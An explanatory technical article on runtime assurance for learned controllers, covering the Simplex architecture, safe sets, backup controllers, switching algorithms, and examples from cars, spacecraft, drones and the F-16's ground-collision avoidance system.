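# Runtime assurance for learned controllers: giving up some performance for predictable behaviour

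## What the override design is and what evaluators ask for

Runtime assurance is a way to design a control system so that a controller nobody has fully verified can run a machine safely. While the machine operates, a separate component checks each of the controller's commands and overrides or changes any that could lead to an unsafe state. Engineers have built versions of this design for aircraft, spacecraft, cars and walking robots, often without using the name. Automatic emergency braking is one example. Machine learning has brought the design new attention. The system gives up some performance, and in return the people who must approve it can say in advance which states it will never enter.

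A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. Many times a second, it takes in the state of the system (for an aircraft, its position, speed and attitude) and outputs a command, such as an angle for the elevator. Engineers write a classical controller as a few equations, while a learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, produced by training. In reinforcement learning, a common method for control, the network tries commands over many simulated runs, and an algorithm adjusts its numerical weights to make commands that led to higher scores more likely. The trained network may fly the aircraft better than the equations do, but nobody can tell from reading its weights what it will command at a given speed and height.

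### Why testing and proof fall short

Evaluators are the certification authorities, test pilots, operators and others who decide whether a system may be used. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines four terms they use that are easy to confuse. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements. Validation assesses whether it meets the needs of its users, since the requirements themselves may be wrong. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system works as intended. Certification determines whether it conforms to the standards for its class of system.

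Civil aviation can require a great deal of evidence because catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable". A 1988 US Federal Aviation Administration circular, cited by Hobbs and colleagues, sets the threshold for that term at one failure per billion flight hours. For safety-critical computers in general, Lala and Harper put the highest acceptable failure rate between about one per ten thousand hours and one per ten billion hours, depending on whether the use is military or civil.

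An evaluator could not practically establish the one-in-a-billion figure by flight testing. The course slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* give the usual reliability formula, in which the chance of flying *t* hours without a failure is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate per hour. By this formula, ruling out a rate worse than one in a billion with 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. The count would also restart each time the network was retrained. Simulation is much faster, but the quality of its evidence depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

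A proof would avoid the counting, because it covers every state at once. This is often feasible for a controller made of a few equations. The common kind of neural network, however, divides its possible inputs into a huge number of small regions and applies a different linear formula in each. A proof has to account for every region, and for what happens over repeated cycles as each command changes the state and the new state goes back into the network. Researchers have managed this for some neural controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity of such systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. Little had changed by October 2026, when *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the problem for machines that run on large general models. It found that tests of a model's accuracy gave limited evidence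 about the safety of the whole system, and that formal verification scaled badly. Specification was also a difficulty, because someone has to define correct behaviour before anyone can prove that a network is correct.

### One control cycle

Runtime assurance relies on proofs about the components around the network, so the network itself can remain unproved. The design has three parts. The primary controller is the high-performance network being supervised. The monitor checks whether each of the network's commands may pass. If one may not, a simpler backup controller takes over to keep the system safe or bring it to a safe state.

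Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a wall throughout. Every tenth of a second, the sensors report the car's distance and speed, and the primary controller outputs a command, such as full throttle. The monitor computes where the car would be a tenth of a second after carrying out that command, and whether the brakes could still stop it short of the wall from there. If so, the monitor passes the command on unaltered. Otherwise, it discards the command and the car gets the backup's command, which is full braking. The cycle repeats with the next measurements.

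The monitor has to look ahead because a car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles an hour has not yet broken any safety rule but can no longer avoid crashing. Engineers call the states that currently break no safety rule the constraint set. The safe set, or envelope, contains the states from which the system can stay inside the constraint set from then on. Engineers either compute the envelope beforehand or have the system check each cycle whether it is still inside, by simulating the backup manoeuvre. A mechanism that turns a requested command into a safe one is called a safety filter. Switching to a backup is the simplest kind, and other kinds change the command as little as possible.

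The cycle does not depend on what the primary controller is. In the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, the primary controller is the human pilot. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a patient who can press a button for more morphine after surgery. The infusion pump has to be safe even though no one can verify the patient's behaviour.

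### Simplex and the fear of upgrades

Many people invented the override design independently, but the version used with today's learned controllers descends from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s to deal with the difficulty of changing old software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had improved a factory's yield on a pilot plant with a fairly small change to the process. The line manager refused to install the change because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify that code had stopped all production.

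The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and use the majority result. This guards against a broken computer, but not against design errors, which every copy shares. It also produces what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If only a minority of the computers are upgraded, the rest outvote them, however good the new version is, but if the majority are upgraded, a bug in the new version brings down the system.

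Sha and colleagues dropped the requirement that redundant controllers agree. Two controllers may give different commands as long as both satisfy the same requirements, just as an oxygen mask can stand in for an airliner's pressurised cabin despite being very different. The computers evaluate a new controller by its effect on the plant. Sha and colleagues divided the plant's states into operational states, "mishap" states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. Protection activates when the plant leaves the operational states.

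They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Members of the audience could rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked, and the report states that control performance could only improve. The report gives no trial counts or failure rates. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same architecture to a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. Sha published the general principle in 2001 under the title "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation written under Sha, describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

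Sha illustrates the design with two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program sorts the list first, but only through a small verified component that lets it rearrange items and prevents it from adding, deleting or altering them. The system then checks that the list is in order, which takes far less work than sorting it. If the fast program runs late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, however badly the fast program performs.

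Sha points out that control is harder to check than sorting, because often nobody can determine whether a command is correct. But a monitor can determine whether the state that follows is still recoverable. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others, so the override does not prevent poor performance.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from practice. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. For the arrangement to work, Sha writes, the 777 should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope even while the normal controller is flying. The design therefore limits the normal controller's performance, because it may not put the aircraft in a state the secondary controller couldn't handle.

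### Three meanings of "predictable"

When evaluators ask for a predictable system they may want any of three properties, and the override supplies only one of them.

Repeatability means that the same input always gives the same output. A trained network with frozen weights and no random element is fully repeatable. This is useful for tracing faults, but it does not help a tester predict what the network will do in an untested state. The old voting schemes depended on all copies giving the same output for the same input, a requirement that Sha and colleagues deliberately dropped.

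Bounded behaviour means knowing in advance which states the system will never enter. The override can guarantee this if the monitor and backup are sound and the model of the machine is accurate enough.

Forecastable behaviour is a stronger property. It means an observer can say what the system will do next. The override provides this only while the backup has control, since a simple manoeuvre such as full braking is easy to foresee. Someone standing beside the wall can know that the car will stop in time without knowing whether it will approach slowly or race up and brake at the last moment. Retraining the network could completely change how the car drives without changing the guarantee. The guarantee may be enough for an authority concerned with collisions, but it is less obviously enough for a passenger, or for a pilot who has to share the controls.

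### Why an optimizer ends up near the edge

Optimality here means the best possible score on the task objective, such as the shortest time, the least fuel or the highest yield. A controller that scores well often has to operate close to safety limits.

The car example shows why. The car starts at rest 100 metres from the wall, must stop at the wall as soon as possible, and can accelerate and brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. The best solution is full throttle for 50 metres and full braking for the other 50, which takes 10 seconds. Throughout the second half, the car travels at exactly the highest speed from which it can still stop in time. If an engineer caps its speed at half that limit at every distance from the wall, the trip takes nearly 16 seconds. Training that rewards only a fast trip will push a network towards the first solution, where a slightly wet road is enough to cause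 a crash.

Classical control has the same tension. Sha and colleagues note that a fast response requires strong corrections, but corrections that are too strong can make a system unstable and more sensitive to noise. Not every objective pushes a controller toward the safety limit. A car scored on fuel use, for example, would roll up to the wall slowly. Trainers can also subtract points for danger, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that such penalties are hard to weight, can hurt performance in unintended ways, and provide no guarantees once the system is in operation.

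### What still needs proof

The central claim for runtime assurance is that safety does not depend on the learned primary controller. Engineers verify the monitor, the backup controller and the switching mechanism instead. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this work does not get harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when that controller changes. This is the main appeal for developers who retrain a network every few weeks.

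Slagel, White and colleagues, who work on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, give a machine-checked version of the argument in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. They proved a general theorem about Simplex systems in PVS, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The theorem reduces the safety of the whole system to smaller statements. The system must start in a safe state. It must stay safe while the untrusted controller runs, with the monitor checking at least once in every fixed interval. Whenever the monitor's condition fails, the backup must still be able to cope, and from any such point it must keep the system safe for as long as it runs.

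This proof treats the untrusted controller largely as a black box. In an example where one drone follows another, Slagel and colleagues assume that both drones' speeds stay between a fixed minimum and maximum. The proof covers a retrained controller only while that assumption holds. While working on the proof, they found that they also had to require the time between checks to be no longer than the follower takes to brake from its top speed to its minimum. The theorem would not cover a monitor that runs too seldom, even if its logic were perfect.

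Sha lists what engineers must verify about the software: faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, the simple one always runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed possible. Sha and colleagues describe how a faulty program can use more processor time than expected, which can delay the simple component. One of their remedies is to give the safety component higher priority on the processor.

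The claim is fair but conditional. Hobbs and colleagues, who are among its strongest advocates, write that runtime assurance should increase confidence in safety but does not replace having some confidence in the primary controller. An override also adds cost and complexity, with more parts that can fail, more evidence for the certifier to examine and more openings for an attacker. If the system is neither safety-critical nor mission-critical, that may be a needless complication. If a simple controller meets the requirements, or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, they advise against using an override. A designer who wants a learned controller under supervision therefore first has to show that a simple controller alone would not meet the requirements.

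## Defining the safe region and testing each command against it

To write the monitor's test, engineers have to work out which states the machine can still recover from. Those states depend only on the machine, its safety rules and its backup controller.

### The car and the wall in numbers

Hobbs and colleagues describe their car by its position, x₁, and its speed towards the wall, x₂. The position is 0 at the wall and negative in front of it, so a car 8 metres away has x₁ = −8. The controller picks an acceleration between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle), here in metres per second squared. The brakes are weak to keep the arithmetic simple. The only safety rule is that the car must not pass the wall's position, so the constraint set contains every state with x₁ at or below zero, whatever the speed.

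The safe set also has to take the stopping distance into account. A car that brakes fully from speed x₂ needs x₂ seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed, so it covers x₂²/2 metres. It stops in time if that is no more than its distance from the wall, which is −x₁. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives the safe set for a car moving forward:

−2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0

A car that is standing still or reversing away from the wall is safe if x₁ ≤ 0. The left-hand side of the formula works as a safety margin. Eight metres from the wall it equals 16 − x₂², so the highest safe speed there is 4 metres per second. At 5 metres per second the car has not yet hit the wall, but no command can prevent it from doing so.

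Suppose the designer trusts only half the braking force, perhaps because the road might be wet. The stopping distance doubles, and the top safe speed at 8 metres falls to √8, or about 2.83 metres per second. On a dry road, this caution needlessly lowers the permitted speed by 29% at every distance, and a car that follows the limit all the way in takes 5.7 seconds to cover the last 8 metres instead of 4. On a wet road, it prevents a crash, because a car that relied on full braking would start those 8 metres at 4 metres per second and hit the wall at 2.83.

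### Invariance and the largest safe set

A set of states is invariant under a controller if a system that starts in the set and follows that controller never leaves it. A safe set is an invariant set that lies inside the constraint set.

The car's safe set meets this definition under full braking. As the car brakes toward the wall, the distance term −2x₁ and the speed term x₂² shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays constant until the car stops. A car that starts with a margin of zero or more therefore keeps it. For the general case, Hobbs and colleagues use Nagumo's theorem, which requires checking only the edge of the region. Under some smoothness conditions, a set is invariant if the margin is not falling at any state where it equals zero.

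A safe set depends on both the machine and its controller. If the same car had a backup controller that braked only at half force, its safe set would be smaller, however good the brakes were. Engineers can compare a safe set with the viability kernel, which is the largest set inside the constraint set where at least one controller could keep the system within the machine's physical limits. From a state outside the kernel, no controller can prevent a violation.

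For the car, the formula above gives the viability kernel exactly, since no controller can stop the car faster than full braking does. Most real machines have no such obvious best manoeuvre, and their envelopes may be smaller than the kernel, either because the backup is weaker than the best possible controller or because the engineers' calculation missed states from which the backup could have kept the machine safe.

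### Computing the region beforehand

When engineers can write the safe set as a formula, the run-time check is easy because the monitor only has to put the predicted state into the formula. Finding the formula is harder. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a system that behaves like a weight on a damped spring, whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. They use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that always falls as the weight settles. Here it is 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂². If it starts below 1, it stays below 1, and every state where it is below 1 is within both limits. These states form an ellipse that covers about 69% of the permitted square. Some states outside the ellipse are also safe, but this formula cannot prove it.

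The computation needed for a more thorough search grows very quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 10,000 cells for a car with two variables, but 10³² cells for one widely used simulation model of the F-16, which has 16 variables. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) compares two kinds of method available at the time. Methods that treat the problem as a game against the worst possible disturbance can find the largest safe region, but only for small systems. Methods that build the region from simple convex shapes are faster and can handle larger systems, but they may leave out much of the safe region.

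### Simulating the backup instead

The monitor can check whether a particular state is in the safe region by simulating the backup manoeuvre from that state, without mapping the whole region. For most machines this takes a manageable amount of computing, even when mapping the region is infeasible.

A simulation has to end, however, and a car that is safe for the next four seconds may not be safe in the fifth. Designers therefore also specify a backup set, a small region where the system can stay safely indefinitely. For a car, this set contains the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but it can circle in clear air, and a spacecraft can settle into an orbit that keeps its distance from others. If the simulated manoeuvre breaks no rule on the way and ends in the backup set, the system can remain safe indefinitely from the state where it started.

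Even a tiny backup set can give a large safe region. In the spring example, Hobbs and colleagues use the ellipse as the backup set and accept any state from which the weight stays inside the square and ends up in the ellipse. This adds many of the states that the formula missed. A larger backup set shortens the simulation, so designers can choose how much to compute in the months before operation and how much in the milliseconds available during it. Simulation also makes it easier to handle changes such as a new obstacle, because the monitor can update the simulated scene, whereas a stored region would need recomputing.

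The test is only as accurate as the forecast, and longer forecasts are less accurate. If the real brakes are 10% weaker than the model's, the simulation misjudges the stopping point by about 6 centimetres when the car stops from 1 metre per second, and by 89 centimetres from 4 metres per second. A stored region calculated from the same brake figure would also be wrong, but engineers could examine it before anyone drove the car. Nobody inspects the monitor's forecasts, because it makes a new one every cycle. The simulation also checks only a series of points along the path. Hobbs and colleagues note that the system could in principle break a rule between two points, and suggest smaller time steps or slightly stricter rules to prevent this.

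### The two switching algorithms

Hobbs and colleagues give a switching algorithm for each approach. With a stored region, the monitor predicts the state at the end of the cycle and passes the command if that state is in the safe set. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command. The simulation version differs only in the test. The monitor simulates the backup from the predicted state for a fixed number of cycles and passes the command if the simulated path stays in the constraint set throughout and ends in the backup set.

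Suppose a car is 8 metres from the wall, moving at 3.9 metres per second, and each control cycle lasts a tenth of a second. Its margin is 16 − 15.21 = 0.79, so it is just inside the safe set. The primary controller requests full throttle. One cycle later, that would put the car 7.605 metres from the wall at 4.0 metres per second, with a margin of 15.21 − 16 = −0.79. The request fails the test, so the car brakes fully instead. After one cycle of braking, it is 7.615 metres from the wall at 3.8 metres per second, and its margin is still 15.23 − 14.44 = 0.79.

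The simulation version gives the same result. From 7.605 metres at 4.0 metres per second, the simulated car needs 8 metres to stop and ends up 39.5 centimetres past the wall. If the car brakes for that cycle instead, it stops 39.5 centimetres short. The simulation must run long enough for the car to stop. If it covered only three seconds, a car travelling at 3.8 metres per second would still be moving at the end, so the monitor would reject a state from which the car could easily have stopped.

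Coasting for that tenth of a second would also have been safe, with a margin of 0.01, but the switching algorithm can apply only the requested command or full braking. If the primary controller keeps requesting full throttle, the car brakes hard for two seconds, applies full throttle for a tenth of a second, and then brakes hard again until it stops half a centimetre from the wall. The car is safe throughout, but the ride would be uncomfortable. Filters based on barrier functions intervene more gently.

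### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in the safe set now. If the request passes, the next state is in the safe set because the monitor has checked that it is. If the request fails, the backup acts, and the next state is in the safe set because the set is invariant under the backup. In both cases the system starts the next cycle in the safe set, so it stays there for as long as it runs.

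In the simulation version, a system one cycle into a successful backup manoeuvre can still reach the backup set by completing the manoeuvre, and it can stay there once it arrives. The states that pass the test therefore form an invariant set, even though nobody has written that set down.

The argument assumes nothing about the primary controller, so it holds whatever command that controller outputs. It does assume that the system starts inside the safe set, that this set is invariant under the backup, and that the backup's command reaches the brakes. The monitor must receive the exact current state, so a faulty sensor can make it fail. The model must predict the next state exactly, and the monitor must finish its test within the cycle. Because the algorithms treat time as a series of steps, the proof covers the state only at each tenth of a second, and the motion in between must be handled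 separately. The guarantee covers only the rules included in the constraint set.

### Simulating the wrong controller

Simulating the primary controller rather than the backup, and switching only when the forecast shows a collision in the next few seconds, does not guarantee safety. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this and reports that the design is popular, including in work on aircraft collision avoidance.

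When the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 3.9 metres per second, a one-second forecast at full throttle shows no crash, because the car ends the second 3.6 metres from the wall. But it is then moving at 4.9 metres per second and needs 12 metres to stop. By the time the forecast shows a crash, the backup can no longer prevent it.

A longer forecast would help this car, but it would not solve the problem in general. Miller and colleagues construct a small system in which a single command from the primary controller makes a violation inevitable, and the violation can be delayed beyond any chosen forecast length. The flaw also appeared in two of their three simulated variations of a cruise-control task, where a monitor that simulated the primary controller let the following car break its minimum distance from the car ahead. The test that Hobbs and colleagues use fixes this flaw by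 requiring that the backup be able to recover from the state after the command.

### When the forecast has to allow for disturbances

Wind, slopes and worn parts push a machine off the path its model predicts, so engineers add a disturbance term to the model and assume limits on its size. A set of states is robustly invariant if the controller keeps the system inside it under every disturbance within those limits.

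Suppose a slope can add or remove up to 0.1 metres per second squared from the car's acceleration. In the worst case, full braking then delivers 0.9 metres per second squared, and the top safe speed at 8 metres drops from 4 to 3.79 metres per second. The car in the worked example, travelling at 3.9 metres per second, would already have been outside the envelope.

Once disturbances are allowed, the monitor must compute the reachable set for the simulation test instead of a single path. This is the set of all states the system could be in at each moment under any permitted disturbance. The whole set must stay within the rules and end inside the backup set. The reachable set grows as the forecast gets longer. After four seconds, the slope alone leaves the car's position uncertain by 80 centimetres in either direction.

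Computing exact reachable sets is usually too slow for a control loop. Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, enclose the set in a box. They find the box's corners by simulating one disturbance-free system with twice as many variables as the original, which takes little more computation than an ordinary forecast. Because the box contains the true set, the result is conservative but never unsafe. Setting up the doubled system still requires someone who knows the machine well. The method also lets the system leave the backup set, provided the backup controller can bring it back within a fixed time.

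Wabersich and Zeilinger limit the growth in another way. Their backup plan includes a correction that steers the machine back towards the planned path whenever it drifts, so the real state stays within a tube of fixed width around that path. The planner tightens the safety rules by the width of the tube. The method works for linear models, in which effects add up, and treats the model's errors as a further disturbance. All of these methods depend on the assumed limits, so their proofs don't cover a gust stronger than the designers allowed for.

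### Dropping the verified backup

Everything described so far relies on a verified backup controller. Producing one is not very hard for a braking car, but for a group of aircraft in crowded airspace it may be nearly as hard as producing a verified primary controller.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its monitor always stores a plan, which is a list of commands it has found will keep the system safe indefinitely. In each cycle, the primary controller requests a command, and the backup controller proposes a new plan that begins with that command. The monitor simulates the new plan and, if it is safe, stores it in place of the old one. The system then carries out the first command of the stored plan. When only one command remains, the system repeats it indefinitely.

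For the car at 8 metres and 3.9 metres per second, the stored plan might be 39 cycles of full braking followed by standing still. The primary controller commands full throttle, and the backup generates a new plan with one cycle of throttle followed by 40 of braking. The simulation of this plan shows the car hitting the wall, so the monitor rejects it and carries out the first braking command of the stored plan, leaving 38. The car still has a working plan even if the backup produces a bad one, crashes or takes too long.

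Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems. Under the safety theorem, the system never breaks a rule if it starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only safe plans, whatever the primary and backup controllers do. This guarantee is weak on its own, since a monitor that rejected every new plan would also provide it. The transparency theorem gives conditions under which the primary controller always keeps control: each of its commands leaves a way to recover, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor always recognises that plan as safe. Real backup planners can only approximate the second condition. A poor planner no longer endangers the system, but it causes needless interventions.

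Wabersich and Zeilinger had already used the principle of falling back on the last good plan in 2018, for linear systems with disturbances. Their planner searched each cycle for a route to a known safe set and returned to the previous route if it found none. Mehmood and colleagues extended the principle to controllers of any kind.

They tested the design in two simulated case studies. In one, robots start on a circle and must cross to the opposite side without colliding. Both controllers use numerical optimization, which the experimenters cut short to make them unreliable. With seven robots, the backup once produced paths that crossed. The monitor rejected them, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the monitor fell back on the stored plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a required minimum of 1.7.

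The other study uses F-16 aircraft that fly towards the centre of a large circle, with a new decision every two seconds. The backup consists of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were trained to advise one aircraft about one intruder, and here each aircraft followed the advice about the aircraft closest to it. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, under the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet.

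With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex diverted the aircraft much less from their straight courses, which is the gain in transparency that the second theorem is about.

The largest test had fifteen aircraft and 240 state variables, far too many for any stored safe region. The networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The aircraft also circled one another as if at a roundabout, which Mehmood and colleagues had neither programmed nor expected. An evaluator could have known beforehand that no two aircraft would come within 1,500 feet of each other, but could not have forecast the circling.

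A margin of half a foot is comfortable only because the simulated aircraft followed the model perfectly. Mehmood and colleagues tested their uncertainty checks only on the robots. For seven robots with a total of 28 variables, computing the reachable sets took 2 milliseconds or less on a laptop, which is easily fast enough.

Speed is a more serious concern for the aircraft. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. With fifteen aircraft, a two-second decision period therefore leaves time to simulate only about seven seconds of flight, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. This limit isn't fundamental, because the code was written in Python and could run on several processors at once. But even when running out of time is safe, it takes control away from the primary controller, because the monitor keeps to the old plan.

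### Learning when to switch

An envelope includes only states from which the backup can recover. Miller and colleagues describe a system in which the backup would fail from a certain state but the primary controller would recover. The envelope excludes that state, so in their example the primary controller never acts, although letting it act every time would have been safe.

They propose training the switching rule instead of deriving it. A neural network observes the state and chooses which of the two controllers to use, and reinforcement learning rewards it for every step in which it chooses the primary controller. Entering an unsafe state brings a penalty. Since Hobbs and colleagues had warned that such penalties are hard to weight, the contribution here is a formula for a penalty that is certain to be large enough:

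penalty = r / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

Here r is the largest reward for a single step, n is the number of states, and γ is the discount factor, which is slightly below 1. A reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ, so the rule's total discounted reward is at most r/(1 − γ). A fixed rule that ever reaches an unsafe state does so in fewer than n steps, so even after discounting, the penalty exceeds all the reward the rule could collect. So if the best rule has a total score of zero or more, it is safe, and no other safe rule scores higher.

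The formula is unusable if n is the true number of states. With the γ of 0.995 that Miller and colleagues used in training, a million states would require a penalty more than 2,000 digits long. They instead set n to the number of steps in a training run. For runs of 400 steps, this makes the penalty about 1,500 times the reward for a single step.

They compared the trained rules with a monitor that computes every state the primary controller could reach over a short period and switches if any is unsafe. The table gives the average share of time the primary controller was in control over 100 randomised simulations.

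| Task for the following vehicle | Learned rule | Reachable-set rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following a turning vehicle | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Following an aircraft among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers in formation | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The learned rule used the primary controller much more in three tasks and less in two. For those two, Miller and colleagues conclude that training had produced a safe rule but not the best one. In the formation task, the learned rule took 6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 876 for the reachable-set calculation.

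Neither rule caused a violation in any of these runs, but 100 runs without a failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. The theorem does not guarantee that the trained rule is safe, because it applies to an exactly optimal rule and training only approximates one. The comparison monitor had no guarantee either, except in cruise control, because in the other tasks it predicted future states under the primary controller.

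A more basic objection is that the learned switching rules are themselves neural networks, with between half a million and two million parameters, so the design has an unverified network in the one place where it needed a proof.

### Enlarging the region during operation

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, reduce conservatism while still proving safety. They start with a small set of states proved safe before operation and extend it only where the primary controller's commands would take the system. This avoids mapping regions that the system will never visit.

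When the primary controller requests a command that would take the system outside the known set, the monitor computes what the backup would do from there. If every possible path stays within the rules and either leads back into the known set or settles into a loop of its own, the monitor adds those states to the set and lets the command through. Otherwise, it can try to repair the backup by searching for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads from the new state back to the known set. If it finds none, the backup takes over.

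They illustrate this with a system whose single variable has to stay between −3 and 8, and a primary controller that pushes it as high as possible. The initial safe set runs from −1 to 2. When the primary controller commands a move to 4, the proof succeeds and the set grows to include 4. When it commands a move to 6, the proof fails because the backup as written would let the variable keep rising past 8. The search finds that two "down" commands in a row solve the problem and adds them to the backup. After one more repair, the safe set extends to 8.

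The main test used a simulated racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The car had to stay on the track, and whenever it entered the outer 10% on either side, it had to leave again within two time units. The backup steered the car to the centre line and stopped it. Computing the initial set took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. During the race, an ordinary check took around 10 milliseconds, and a proof for a new state took less than a second. The first lap needed many new proofs. Later laps still needed about 40 each because the car never came round in exactly the same position.

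To cover more states with each proof, the monitor pads the new state with a block of neighbouring states and tries to prove them all safe together. Larger blocks need fewer proofs, but those proofs fail more often. Over 15,000 cycles, quadrupling the padding cut successful extensions from 2,945 to 803 and raised backup interventions from 123 to 268, still under 2% of cycles. Repairing the backup was much slower. Ten simulated laps took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing repairs in a simulator before deployment.

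These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the simulated car could change speed instantly and so had no stopping distance, which is the whole difficulty in the problem of the car and the wall. The simulated car still had to plan ahead for bends, because it could turn by only about 10 degrees per cycle.

For an evaluator, a growing envelope changes only the point at which the backup intervenes. The safety rules stay fixed and every extension comes with a proof, so the states that the rules forbid are still out of reach on the tenth lap. But a driver who learned on the first lap where the car takes over would find on the next that the limit had moved.

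## The simple controller that takes over

The monitor's test is only as good as the backup controller it relies on. From every state in the envelope, the backup has to bring the machine to a state where it can stay safely, without causing a new danger on the way or after it arrives. Full braking does this for a car when a wall is the only obstacle, but most machines are harder to bring to a safe state.

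### Somewhere safe to stay

Hobbs and colleagues consider a spacecraft flying near another one in a circular orbit. It must keep a minimum distance from the other craft and not run out of fuel. With its engine off, it can stay still relative to the other craft only if it is directly ahead or behind on the same orbit. If it hovers above the other craft, it has to keep thrusting, so it is safe only until the tank is empty. It can also coast around the other craft without using fuel, on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. This ellipse works as a backup set as long as half its width is more than the minimum distance.

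Both answers come from orbital mechanics. Hobbs and colleagues note that designers commonly use their knowledge of the particular machine to find backup sets. They also warn that many of these sets have no thickness, so the slightest disturbance pushes the machine out. The backup therefore needs to steer the machine back when it drifts, or the designers need to find a larger safe region around the set.

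Hobbs and colleagues use the word innocuity for the requirement that a component does no unacceptable harm to the rest of the system. A backup that opened a lift's doors to free the passengers would fail this requirement if the lift were still moving. Designers handle such cases with interlocks, which prevent two conditions from occurring together. An interlock may block a manoeuvre that looks safe in the model of the machine's motion, for example when a robot is attached to another robot and a sudden move would damage both.

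### Handing control back

Designers also have to decide when the backup returns control to the primary controller. In an unlatched design, this happens as soon as the monitor's test passes again, as in the earlier car examples. In a latched design, the backup keeps control until a separate release condition holds, such as the end of a fixed time, arrival at a particular state, or approval from a person who has looked into the problem.

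An unlatched design can switch rapidly. Suppose the wall is gone and the car's only safety rule is a top speed of 4 metres per second. The primary controller requests full throttle in every cycle. At 4 metres per second the monitor blocks the request, and the car brakes to 3.9. Full throttle is now safe for one cycle, which takes the car back to 4, and the monitor blocks the next request. The car never breaks the rule, but it changes between full throttle and full braking ten times a second. Engineers call this chatter, and Hobbs and colleagues list its consequences as worn actuators, interruptions to onboard components and an unpleasant ride.

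A latch that holds the brakes until the car has slowed to 3.5 metres per second reduces switching between the controllers to twice a second. The ride is smoother, but the average speed falls by about 5%, from 3.95 to 3.75 metres per second. Designers can also blend the two controllers' commands near the edge of the envelope instead of switching between them.

The latch does not weaken the safety proof, because the backup can keep the system safe for as long as it has control. But the release condition may not be met for a long time, or ever, and if it depends on a person, that person has to be available.

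### A ground-collision system for human pilots

The backup controller with the clearest service record is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over from a human pilot who is about to fly into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* cites US Air Force statistics in which 75% of F-16 pilot deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Pilots black out in hard turns, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget about the ground.

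Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with a terrain profile drawn from a stored elevation map. When the predicted path touches the profile plus a safety buffer, an autopilot takes control. It rolls the aircraft until the wings are level, then pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. Control then returns to the pilot. In the terms used above, the system simulates its backup to decide when to act, and it latches until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

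Recovering from a steeper dive takes much more height. At a constant 400 knots, a 5 g pull uses about 470 feet to get out of a 30-degree dive and about 1,670 feet to get out of a 60-degree dive. The aircraft rolls before it pulls, and in the 60-degree dive it loses nearly 600 additional feet for each second it spends rolling.

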